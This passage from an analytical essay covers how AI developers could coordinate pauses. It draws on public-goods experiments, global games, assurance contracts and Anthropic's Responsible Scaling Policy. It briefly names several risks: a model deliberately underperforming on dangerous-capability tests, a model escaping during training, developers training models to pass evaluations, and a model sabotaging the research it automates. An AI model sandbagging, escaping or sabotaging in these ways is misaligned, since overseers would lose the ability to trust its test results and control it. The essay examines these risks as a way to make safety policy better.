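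First-round payments predicted a group's later payments much better than its proposals did. In the two uncertain versions, each extra euro a group paid in the first round was associated with about €5.65 more over the other nine rounds, while an extra euro in the average proposal was associated with only €0.66 more. The group that gave the least in the whole experiment paid €6 in the first round and €26 in total. Among the groups with unknown odds, the one that gave the most started with €14 and reached €118.

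Dannenberg and colleagues interpret early payments as a costly signal. Many people are conditional cooperators, who will give if enough others do but don't want to be exploited. In most groups with a high first round, every player paid €2, which would have reassured such people. Another explanation is that generous groups paid more throughout. The researchers can't fully separate the two because they did not assign some groups to start high. The players' accounts give some support to the signal explanation. With unknown odds, 40 percent said they had paid less than planned because others had paid little, compared with 25 percent with equal odds and 3 percent when the threshold was known.

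Changing the rules can also protect conditional cooperators. Kurzban (2001) describes an earlier experiment by Chen and Komorita, in which one version made each pledge binding on the whole group, so the others had to give the same amount. A player who pledges under this rule can't be left paying alone. Dannenberg and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of how cooperation often improves when players can commit to each other.

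### Rich and poor players

Every player in these games started with the same amount of money, so an equal split was an obvious choice. AI developers are much less alike. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when some players are richer than others.

In Magdeburg, 240 students played a game in groups of six. Each student had €40, and each group had ten rounds to contribute enough to reach a known target of €120. A group that missed the target had a 50% chance of losing all its remaining money.

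The computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it charged every player €2 a round. In the other half, it charged three players €4 a round and the other three nothing. Every group therefore had €36 towards the target when the students took over, but the unequal groups had three poor players with €28 each and three rich players with €40. The rich players represented countries that had grown wealthy while using up more than their share of the atmosphere.

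In half of the groups of each kind, the players also made non-binding pledges about how much they would pay, after the third round and again after the seventh.

| | Groups that reached the target without pledges | Groups that reached the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The poor players had a good reason to resist an equal split. The group still needed €84, or €14 from each player. A poor player who paid €14 would keep €14, but would average the same by paying nothing and accepting a 50% chance of losing all €28. A rich player who paid €14 would keep €26, but would average only €20 by gambling. The rich could pay up to €6 more each without doing worse than if they gambled. If they paid €20 each and the poor paid €8 each, everyone would finish with €20.

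The successful groups came close to this. Over the whole game, including the rounds that the computer controlled, their rich and poor players each paid about €20. Their rich players also showed early that they would pay more. In the fourth round, the first in which they had a choice, they paid an average of €3.17, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed.

Pledges probably helped because they let the rich announce this at the start. Players mostly kept their word. In the last three rounds, the unequal groups pledged an average of €32.6 and paid €31.8. Unlike the players who broke their pledges under threshold uncertainty, these students knew the target, so they had an incentive to be honest. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a report on a later experiment, found that communication improved results by helping cooperative players persevere but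 did not sway genuine free riders.

Each version had only ten groups, so the differences in success rates are suggestive at best. The fall from five to two could easily be due to chance, and even the rise from two to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The general finding that inequality is harmful has more support. According to the review in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, many experiments have found that unequal starting wealth tends to reduce cooperation and that the rich often give a smaller share of their money than the poor.

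These results don't show how rich and poor players would behave if the threshold were uncertain, a question Tavoni and colleagues left to later research. Early payments by the rich might matter even more then, since early payments best predicted later cooperation in the ambiguity experiment. But the rich would also have less reason to make them, because they could no longer be sure that paying more would prevent the loss.

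### Students playing for small sums

Students playing for an hour are an imperfect stand-in for companies. In the experiment on inequality, 60 percent of the players studied economics or business, and 88 percent had taken part in at least three earlier experiments. They decided alone, under nicknames, and never had to explain a broken pledge to anyone. A developer has to satisfy investors, staff and perhaps a board, and its promises are public. That could make its pledges more reliable, although competition could make them less so.

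The stakes were also small. The players earned an average of €17.23 and could lose only money that the researchers had given them. People might behave differently if every payoff were a million times larger, even though the theoretical incentives would be the same, at least for players who don't mind risk.

Groups succeed more often when the danger is larger relative to the cost. Tavoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Milinski and co-authors in which missing the target brought a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing everything. The shares of groups that succeeded were 50, 10 and 0 percent respectively. The 10 percent success rate at the 50 percent risk is well below the five in ten that Tavoni and colleagues found among equal players without pledges. The main difference in design was that their own experiment opened with three rounds in which the computer made everyone pay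 €2. These forced equal payments may have helped, or results may just vary a good deal between small experiments.

Three of the experiments in this section also come from the same laboratory in Magdeburg and share an author, Astrid Dannenberg. The Australian experiment is therefore an important independent check on the finding about pledges, but this section has no similar check on the finding about early signals from the rich.

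### Three rules for dividing the cost

People can reasonably divide a burden in several ways. Everyone could pay the same amount or the same share of their wealth, or those who caused more of the risk could pay more.

Suppose a leading AI developer has 90 units of money and a trailing developer has 30. To avoid a disaster, they must spend 40 between them on safety work. If they spend less, there is an even chance that both lose everything they have left. Suppose also that the leader has caused 90 percent of the risk. The three rules then give these results:

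| Rule | Leader pays | Trailing developer pays | Leader keeps | Trailing developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 20 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Equal shares of wealth (one third) | 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| In proportion to the risk caused | 36 | 4 | 54 | 26 |

If neither pays anything, the leader can expect to keep 45 and the trailing developer 15. Equal payments would leave the trailing developer with only 10, so it will reject them. Both developers do better under either of the other rules than if neither pays. The leader would do better even if it paid the full 40, since it would keep 50.

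Both developers want to reach the same target. But any split in which the trailing developer pays between 0 and 15 is stable, because neither can do better by changing its own payment. Within that range, whatever one developer saves, the other has to pay. Each therefore has a reason to insist on the rule that suits it and hope the other gives way.

If neither does, they can fail while each believes it has been fair. Suppose the leader pays a third of its wealth, or 30, and the trailing developer pays 4 for its share of the risk. Their total of 34 is 6 short. After the gamble, the leader can expect to keep 30 and the trailing developer 13, both less than if they had paid nothing. A developer that doubts the other will accept its rule may therefore prefer not to pay at all.

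People also tend to think the rule that favours them is fairer. When Tavoni and colleagues asked players in the unequal groups whether the rich should pay more in the rounds they controlled, 90 percent of the poor agreed, but only 62 percent of the rich. Among the rich, agreement was 75 percent in groups that succeeded and 53 percent in groups that failed.

In the unequal groups that failed, both the rich and the poor players could truthfully say that they had paid more. Poor players paid an average of €18.17 over the whole game, and rich players paid €12.83. But €12 of each poor player's total came from the opening rounds, when the computer set the payments. Counting only what players chose to pay, the rich gave about twice as much as the poor.

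AI developers could easily have the same argument about when to start counting. A company that has already held back a model would want that to count towards its share. Developers could also disagree about who caused the risk. A trailing developer might blame the company that built the most capable models, while the leader might say that pressure from competitors behind it forced it to move quickly.

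The richer side may also have more influence over the target. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, in *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, let groups with unequal wealth choose among several projects, each with its own funding threshold. The groups tended to choose and successfully fund the project their wealthiest member preferred.

An uncertain threshold makes it harder for developers to agree on how much each should contribute. If they know they need 40 units, they can see that pledges of 30 and 4 fall 6 short before anyone contributes. If the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 60, a total of 34 has a 35 percent chance of being enough. The trailing developer can then defend its 4 units as a reasonable contribution, and the leader can't prove that they aren't.

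The leader could try to break the deadlock by paying first, as the rich players did in the successful groups. If the target is known to be 40 and the leader has paid 30, the trailing developer can secure 20 by paying the remaining 10. But the leader has then lost much of its bargaining power, because it would rather pay the last 10 itself and keep 50 than face an even chance of losing its remaining 60. The trailing developer may therefore wait for the leader to pay. The leader can reduce this risk by paying in small steps and making each one conditional on a payment from its rival.

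## Proposals for pauses that depend on other developers or on a quorum

Two developers can move forward in small steps, each waiting for the other to match its last step. With five or more developers, this bargaining soon becomes unworkable, so some proposals set one condition for everyone in advance, such as a failed test at any developer or a minimum number of signatures.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

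In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme in which one dangerous model halts work on similar models across the industry. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. A model that shows such a capability strongly enough fails the evaluation.
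2. The developer of the failed model stops training it and doesn't release it. It also holds back similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers receive notice and take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, protects it from theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer. It also adds controls, such as limits on who may use the model.
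5. Developers resume work once they have reached a safety threshold.

A developer can restrict access to a model only if the model runs on computers it controls. Participants would therefore have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models, since they can't recall downloaded copies.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the safety threshold might be stricter than the threshold that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests for the model to pass before work on it resumes. Otherwise a developer could adjust the model until it just passed the test it had failed. They also expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed, so who decides when to resume matters a great deal.

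Alaga and Schuett leave the scheme's main terms undefined: how dangerous a capability must be, which models count as similar, and how safe is safe enough. The definition of similarity largely determines who bears the burden of pausing. Suppose the failed model took 100 units of computing power to train. If "similar" means at least 80 units, a rival whose model took 70 can carry on and close the gap while the leader waits. If it means at least 30, the rival has to stop too, though its model may be much less dangerous.

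### From public pressure to law

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or an outside party | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
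| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Under voluntary pausing, developers would publish their test results before releasing a model, so outside researchers could raise concerns and press for a pause. Each developer would decide how long its pause lasted. This version was closest to what developers already did in 2023, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others.

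A pausing agreement is a contract between developers. Each promises to have its models tested, to report failures to the others and to pause when any of them reports one. Courts in many countries are reluctant to force a party to carry out a contract, so a developer might pay the penalty instead of pausing. In a variation, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership.

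In the mutual auditor version, every developer signs a separate contract with the same testing organisation. The auditor may tell the others about a failure, and nobody resumes without its permission. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes closest to being both useful and achievable. But developers would have to give one organisation the power to cost them millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, partly on the basis of subjective judgements.

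In the long run, they want governments to require pauses by law. A regulator could investigate and impose fines, and a democratic government would have a say in a decision that affects public safety. But legislation takes time, developers may lobby to weaken it, and a regulator may prefer not to enforce it.

### False alarms, gaming and progress during a pause

A leading developer could fake a failed test to hold its rivals back. Alaga and Schuett think transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would make this risky, because several teams would have to take part in the deception. If developers use different auditors, a trailing developer might also want to trigger a pause to catch up. Both deceptions are easier when the threshold is vague, because nobody can then show that the alarm was false.

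Developers could also cheat in the other direction by training a dangerous model to pass the tests. Auditors can make this harder by keeping their test questions private. They also have to check that the model they tested is the one that goes on sale. The version of GPT-4 that outside auditors examined, for example, differed from the one OpenAI released.

Even if developers keep to a pause, they could go on improving their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once when they regain full use of their computers. This might cause a sudden jump in capability. Some safety research, such as training models on human feedback, also makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett therefore want the pause to limit capabilities research as well as releases, and suggest capping the computing power available for safety work.

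A pause is hardest to enforce when it would cost a developer the most money. A developer with a very profitable model may decide that the money is worth the damage to its reputation. Penalties tied to revenue would help, and cloud providers could state in their terms of service that they will cut off computing power during a pause. Antitrust law is another obstacle. An independent auditor might reduce it by passing on warnings so that competitors don't have to contact each other directly.

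Alaga and Schuett admit that the case for the scheme is based on plausibility and that there is no empirical evidence for it yet. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But people can agree with that statement and still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

### When developers read the same trigger differently

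Suppose five developers have promised to pause if models become dangerous enough, but each decides for itself whether that has happened. Pausing is worth 4 to a developer if all four rivals also pause and −6 if any of them continues. Not pausing is worth 0. If p is the chance that all four rivals pause, the expected value of pausing is 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6. A developer should therefore pause only if it is more than 60 percent sure that all four will.

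Suppose one developer thinks the trigger has been met, and each rival independently reaches the same conclusion with some probability. Assume for now that every rival that agrees will pause.

| Chance that each rival reads the trigger as met | Chance that all four do | Expected value of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 41% | −1.9 |

Pausing is worthwhile only if each of the four rivals has at least about an 88 percent chance of agreeing that the trigger has been met. A 90 percent chance is only just enough, and at 80 percent the developer should continue, even though it believes the trigger has been met and expects each rival individually to agree. With a fifth rival, even 90 percent would be too low, because all five would agree only 59 percent of the time.

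The rivals face the same calculation. At 80 percent, a rival that also thinks the trigger has been met will expect at least one other developer to disagree, so it will continue too. All five developers could privately conclude that their models are too dangerous and still continue developing them.

A mutual auditor removes this problem by sending every developer the same notice, so each one knows that its rivals have received the same verdict. This helps even if the auditor is no better than the developers at judging danger, because the notice lets them all act at the same time. But some developers may still ignore the notice. If each rival obeys it only 80 percent of the time, the chance of a joint pause is back to 41 percent.

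### Global games

Rivals are most likely to disagree when the danger is near the threshold, but the example assumes that they are as likely to agree about a borderline danger as about an extreme one. Economists study this problem with global games, in which each player receives a slightly different private reading of the facts and has to guess what the others have seen.

Morris and Shin (2000) explain the idea in *Global Games* with Carlsson and van Damme's example of two investors, whose payoffs can also describe two developers deciding whether to pause. If d is the danger, pausing is worth d to a developer when its rival also pauses and d − 1 when the rival continues. Continuing is worth 0 either way.

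If both developers know d exactly, each pauses when d is above 1 and continues when d is below 0, whatever the other does. When d is between 0 and 1, they are in an assurance game, so they may both pause or both continue.

A small error in each developer's reading changes this. Suppose a developer's reading is just above 0. There is about an even chance that its rival's reading is below 0, in which case the rival will continue. Pausing is therefore worth about −0.5, so the developer continues as well. A developer with a slightly higher reading must then allow for a rival that also continues at readings just above 0, so it continues too. Repeating this argument shows that developers continue at any reading below 0.5. The same reasoning, starting just below 1 and working down, shows that they pause at any reading above 0.5.

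In the only outcome that survives, each developer pauses if its reading is above 0.5 and continues if it is below. This holds however small the errors are. If the danger is 0.3, neither developer will pause, even if both know the danger almost exactly and know that a joint pause would benefit them both.

The effect is stronger when everyone has to take part. In the example of the five developers, suppose the value of a joint pause rises with the danger. A developer that pauses while any rival continues still loses 6, except in danger so extreme that each developer would pause alone. A developer with a borderline reading and no other information can't tell where its reading ranks among the five, so it puts the chance that all four rivals have higher readings at one in five. It will pause only if a joint pause is worth at least 24, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 24 then offsets a four-in-five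 chance of losing 6. With perfect common knowledge of the danger, the developers could sustain a joint pause worth any amount above 0.

Public information can prevent this, because anyone who hears an announcement also learns what the others have heard. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bankers who repeat what everyone knows. But public information can also discourage a pause. If a respected auditor announces that a model is probably safe, a developer whose own tests suggest otherwise will expect its rivals to continue. If the public information is precise enough, joint pausing and joint continuing both become stable again. A warning therefore works best if the developers have agreed beforehand how to respond to it.

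Developers could also tell each other their private readings. But Morris and Shin show that this cheap talk can't be fully honest if a player that intends to continue gains from the other's pause, as competing AI developers usually would. This is another reason to have someone outside the competition make the announcement.

### Contracts that bind only when enough parties sign

An assurance contract commits its signatories only if enough of them sign. In the example with five developers, a contract that requires all five signatures is worth 4 to a signatory if everyone signs. If anyone refuses, the pause never starts and the contract is worth 0. As long as signatories keep their word, none of them risks losing 6, so a developer can sign without being 60 percent sure of the others.

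A developer that expects the others to refuse still has no positive reason to sign, and even a small legal bill could deter it. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed solving this by having the contract's organiser promise everyone who signs a bonus, to be paid if too few people sign.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a public project that costs $800 and would be worth $100 to each of ten people. Each must pay $80 for it to go ahead. If the other nine agree to pay, the tenth gains $20 by joining them. If any of the others refuse, a tenth person who agreed gets the money back plus a bonus of, say, $5, so agreeing is better in both cases. Cato Unbound reports that Cason and Zubrickas found in an experiment that such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

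The organiser would pay the bonus only if no pause took place, so the bonus would have to outweigh only the trouble of signing, not the cost of pausing. Holding developers to a successful contract would be harder. An organiser can collect $80 from each donor before construction starts but can't collect a six-month pause in advance, so a developer could sign, wait for its rivals to stop, and then resume development.

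Requiring every signature also gives each party a veto. The parties could instead choose their own conditions. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested this with 195 participants, mostly students, at Heidelberg University. They played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep ten points or put all ten into a common project, and each contribution paid six points to every member of the group. If everyone contributed, each player earned 30 points, compared with 10 if nobody did. But whatever the others did, a player earned four points less by contributing than by keeping the points.

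In some groups, players chose only whether to contribute. In the others, each player could offer to contribute if at least k others did, and could choose k. A computer then found the largest set of contributors whose conditions were all met and collected their points. For example, if three players each required two others and the remaining two refused, the three would contribute.

In half of the experiment's conditions, everyone benefited from the project and knew it. In the other half, each player had a 20 percent chance of getting nothing from it, and players didn't know who would get nothing.

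| | Contribution rate in the last ten rounds, simple choice | Contribution rate in the last ten rounds, conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 60% | 93% |
| Some players may not benefit | 53% | 81% |

The second row counts only players who benefited. The others almost never contributed, much as a developer that sees no danger has no reason to pause. Each player had a 20 percent chance of not benefiting, so about two thirds of groups of five would contain at least one such player. A contract that needed all five signatures would fail in those groups, but players who could choose their own conditions could settle for four.

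Contributions fell over time in the groups without conditional offers, as they usually do in such experiments. Conditional offers prevented this decline, except that cooperation broke down in the last rounds when some players might not benefit. Some players tried to free ride on an arrangement that depended on them, so everyone else's conditions failed. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), the peer-reviewed version of the study, also reports significantly higher contributions with conditional offers.

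The experiment tested conditional promises in a setting close to ideal. The computer correctly checked whether each condition was met and took the points immediately, so no player could break a promise. Players also had 20 rounds to learn, and a bad round cost them a few cents.

### A pledge for AI researchers

In May 2026, an online proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applied the same idea to employees. Each signatory would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier developer signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and provisionally lists seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

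The project would start by surveying employees on whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what was stopping them. If enough people were interested, organisers would build a secure website to collect signatures. It would show how many people had signed at each developer, without naming the developers, and keep signatories' names secret until every developer reached the quorum. The signatories would then either take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research.

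This trigger has a great advantage over a capability threshold, because counting signatures is much easier than measuring danger. But N is hard to choose. If a developer has 1,000 researchers and N is 20, the quorum could take effect without slowing the developer noticeably. If N is 500, the stoppage would hurt the developer, but the organisers might never get the signatures. The organisers could use the survey to ask people for their own conditions, as Reischmann's mechanism does, before fixing a single N for everyone.

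Every developer has to reach the quorum, so the least willing workforce can prevent a pause at all seven. If each developer has an independent 90 percent chance of reaching it, the chance that all seven do is 48 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it falls to 21 percent. Leaving out the two Chinese developers would raise these chances to 59 and 33 percent, but might also make Western researchers less willing to stop. The real chances may be somewhat better, because employees of different companies follow the same news and their decisions are probably not independent.

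Low odds of success matter less to a signatory than to a developer deciding whether to pause, because a signatory loses very little if the pledge fails but stays secret. This also makes the pledge a weak signal, like any commitment that requires little until its trigger is near. The public count is meant to carry more weight than an open letter because signatories are offering to make a personal sacrifice. However, they could withdraw if their circumstances changed, so the real test of their commitment would come when the count neared the quorum.

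Researchers who stopped work could lose their jobs, and some couldn't afford months without pay. Those on work visas such as the H-1B would have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job in the United States. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond dismissal. Individual researchers would bear these consequences, while their employers may replace them or wait for them to return.

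The organisers would also have to confirm that signatories work where they claim to, without alerting the employer. The proposal offers no solution and says there is probably no completely safe way to verify a work email address. Researchers have reason to worry about their employer finding out. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers signed a public letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI (Fortune, 2026). Although the letter didn't ask signatories to stop work, 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous on 28 July, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted online under the title *Pacing the Frontier*.

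One commenter on the proposal questioned whether a walkout would slow AI much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. The commenter also estimated that the less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would fail unless people from companies such as xAI joined the walkout. The proposer replied that developers still need their researchers but agreed that researchers may not have this much influence for much longer.

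### Pausing on a condition or pausing now

Under all these proposals, developers pause only once a condition is met. In an online forum debate held when GPT-4 was the benchmark for a powerful model, participants disagreed about whether to wait. Supporters of an unconditional pause wanted an immediate ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, while supporters of a conditional pause wanted developers to continue until a model reached a set level of risk in standard tests.

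Supporters of waiting argued that a later pause would let safety researchers study more powerful models, which teach them more than weak ones, and that people might accept a longer pause as evidence of danger builds up. Like Karnofsky, they also expected a conditional rule to win wider support than a flat ban, though they accepted that a ban is simpler to explain and harder to game.

One suggested trigger for a pause was a model's ability to complete ten of 12 tasks that ARC Evals (now METR) designed to test whether an AI system could copy itself and survive without human help. The trigger would come too late if a model escaped during training or testing, or deliberately did badly on the tests. A supporter of the proposal thought the chance of either was negligible before a model could complete ten of the tasks.

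Critics were less confident that capabilities would grow gradually enough for the tests to give a warning. If a model that is a good general assistant is only a small step from one that could run a company, developers may have little time between the first failed test and danger, so they would need a wide safety margin, like Karnofsky's buffer. One critic asked how anyone could be sure that tests with a proper margin would not already have triggered a pause.

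Progress during the pause makes the margin harder to set. Suppose that after a model fails, regulators ban any training run that uses more than a fifth of the computing power used to train that model. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year, a run at the legal limit will match the failed model in about two years and four months. Researchers elsewhere, or hobbyists improving public models, could make those advances even if every leading developer had stopped.

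Supporters of a conditional pause replied that regulators should keep testing the strongest models throughout the pause, tighten the limits as methods improve, and withdraw models that people have made too capable. This would again rule out releasing weights. The supporters added that a ban on models above the level of GPT-4 has the same weakness, since better methods would eventually make smaller models dangerous too. The critic answered that an unconditional pause at least starts with the largest margin available.

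Another participant argued that because governments take years to negotiate treaties, a ban on very large models should start at once and last until regulators had a system for judging which ones were dangerous. He didn't think anyone could yet write a clear criterion for too much risk. His opponent answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" is such a criterion, only a cruder one. A flat ban can start before anyone knows how to recognise danger, but if it is meant to be temporary, somebody will still need much the same tests to decide when models are safe enough to continue.

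## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has had a conditional promise to pause for longer than any other developer. It published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first version, it promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in the ninth it promises to delay a model only in situations that also depend on its rivals.

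### The original promise

The 2023 version set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched more dangerous models with stricter protections. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

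Anthropic planned to catch the trigger early by testing its models every three months and keeping a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it had tested and a dangerous one. After a year, it reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without amending the policy, left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and run tests in one field that weren't designed to establish the buffer.

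Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. A test done later may well be more informative, but the loss of the buffer is harder to dismiss, because the buffer was meant to protect against the same uncertainty that led Anthropic to drop it.

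Version 2.0 also required Anthropic to make a case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold, instead of running a fixed list of tests. If it couldn't make that case, it had to strengthen its safeguards, even without evidence that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic's commitment always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable protections. If it did so, it would have to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

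| Version | Trigger | Promised action | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Safeguards fall behind the models | "Temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | Extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough from a threshold | Add safeguards, and don't train or deploy without them | A rival crosses a threshold without comparable safeguards |
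| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | A "highly capable" model, together with evidence about rivals | "Delay AI development and deployment as needed" | The duty lapses if Anthropic loses its lead, or never applies if rivals are careless |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) therefore already allowed an exception if a rival was reckless, though the default was still to hold back. Version 3.0 reversed that default.

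### Claude Opus 4 and the precaution of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. A model reaches the relevant threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic couldn't rule this out.

In one of Anthropic's trials, people who drafted a plan to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. That is a large improvement, but a better plan on paper is still far from a weapon, and nobody knew what score would correspond to real danger. Anthropic didn't need to know, because under the burden of proof from version 2.0 its doubt was enough to bring the ASL-3 protections into force.

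In October 2024, Anthropic had published plans for four layers of defence against misuse:

- Access controls, which let vetted users such as safety testers work under different restrictions.
- Classifiers, which are AI models that check requests and answers while a conversation is going on and can interrupt it.
- Slower monitoring that examines suspicious conversations in more depth afterwards.
- A procedure for spotting new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

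To protect the model's weights, Anthropic required more than one person to authorise access to them and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. The standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders or by employees whom a state had compromised. Version 2.1 had excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to allow than a theft. The company added that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it shortly before it first had to meet the standard.

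The precaution didn't require a pause, and its burden fell mostly on people with harmless questions. Suppose users send ten million harmless biology requests and ten dangerous ones. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks half a percent of the others will stop about ten dangerous requests and 50,000 harmless ones. A developer that wants to miss fewer dangerous requests usually has to block more harmless ones too.

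Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this cost in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the company's classifiers are, and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser ones. Months of work on the classifiers had not solved the problem. He called the experience "very painful" but said that Anthropic would keep the safeguards.

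Anthropic kept its promise in this case, even though doing so burdened the company and its users and it could easily have argued that the evidence was too weak. It was still able to go on selling the model, whereas its next difficult threshold might have required it to stop.

### When AI research counts as automated

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0, because models that speed up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner. Version 2.1, released in March 2025, split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

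Once a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals (goals its developers didn't intend) and explain how it had reduced those risks. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

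The model had already reached the top of most of the automated tests. According to its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's test results, the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it.

Sixteen employees is a small sample, though people who use a model all day may know more about its limits than any test can show. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a unanimous answer would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. They also had a stake in the answer. Anthropic partly made up for this by writing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It thus did much of what the threshold would have required, without declaring that the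 model had crossed it.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined a model as highly capable if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified in version 3.1, dated 2 April, that it meant the pace of progress.

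Researchers have to share scarce chips for their experiments, so progress might rise only with the square root of research effort. In that case, if AI doubled each researcher's productivity, progress would speed up by about 41 percent. Productivity would have to quadruple for the pace to double.

By version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, the threshold had two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second has several conditions:

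1. Anthropic observes, or expects, progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the baseline rate.
2. The baseline is whichever is higher, the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
3. The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research, and not to more staff or more computing power.
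4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate fits two normal years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The second condition settles the case that prompted the July revision, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen from a ninefold to a threefold gain a year, perhaps because chips had run short, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have then doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain. But progress is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives no strong grounds to expect acceleration, and it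 wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, when AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The revised wording is clearer but not much easier to apply. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI, and that pace gets harder to estimate each month as the tools do more of the work. Anthropic's published figures don't provide that estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, but a model could write nearly all the code without speeding up progress if chips or good ideas were in short supply.

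Automating research could also be dangerous even if it doesn't speed research up, because a model that does most of a company's research has many chances to sabotage it. Anthropic has a separate threshold for that danger, but under the current policy, crossing it doesn't oblige the company to delay anything.

### What changed in version 3.0

In version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It called the industry-wide measures recommendations and wrote that it could not commit to following them unilaterally.

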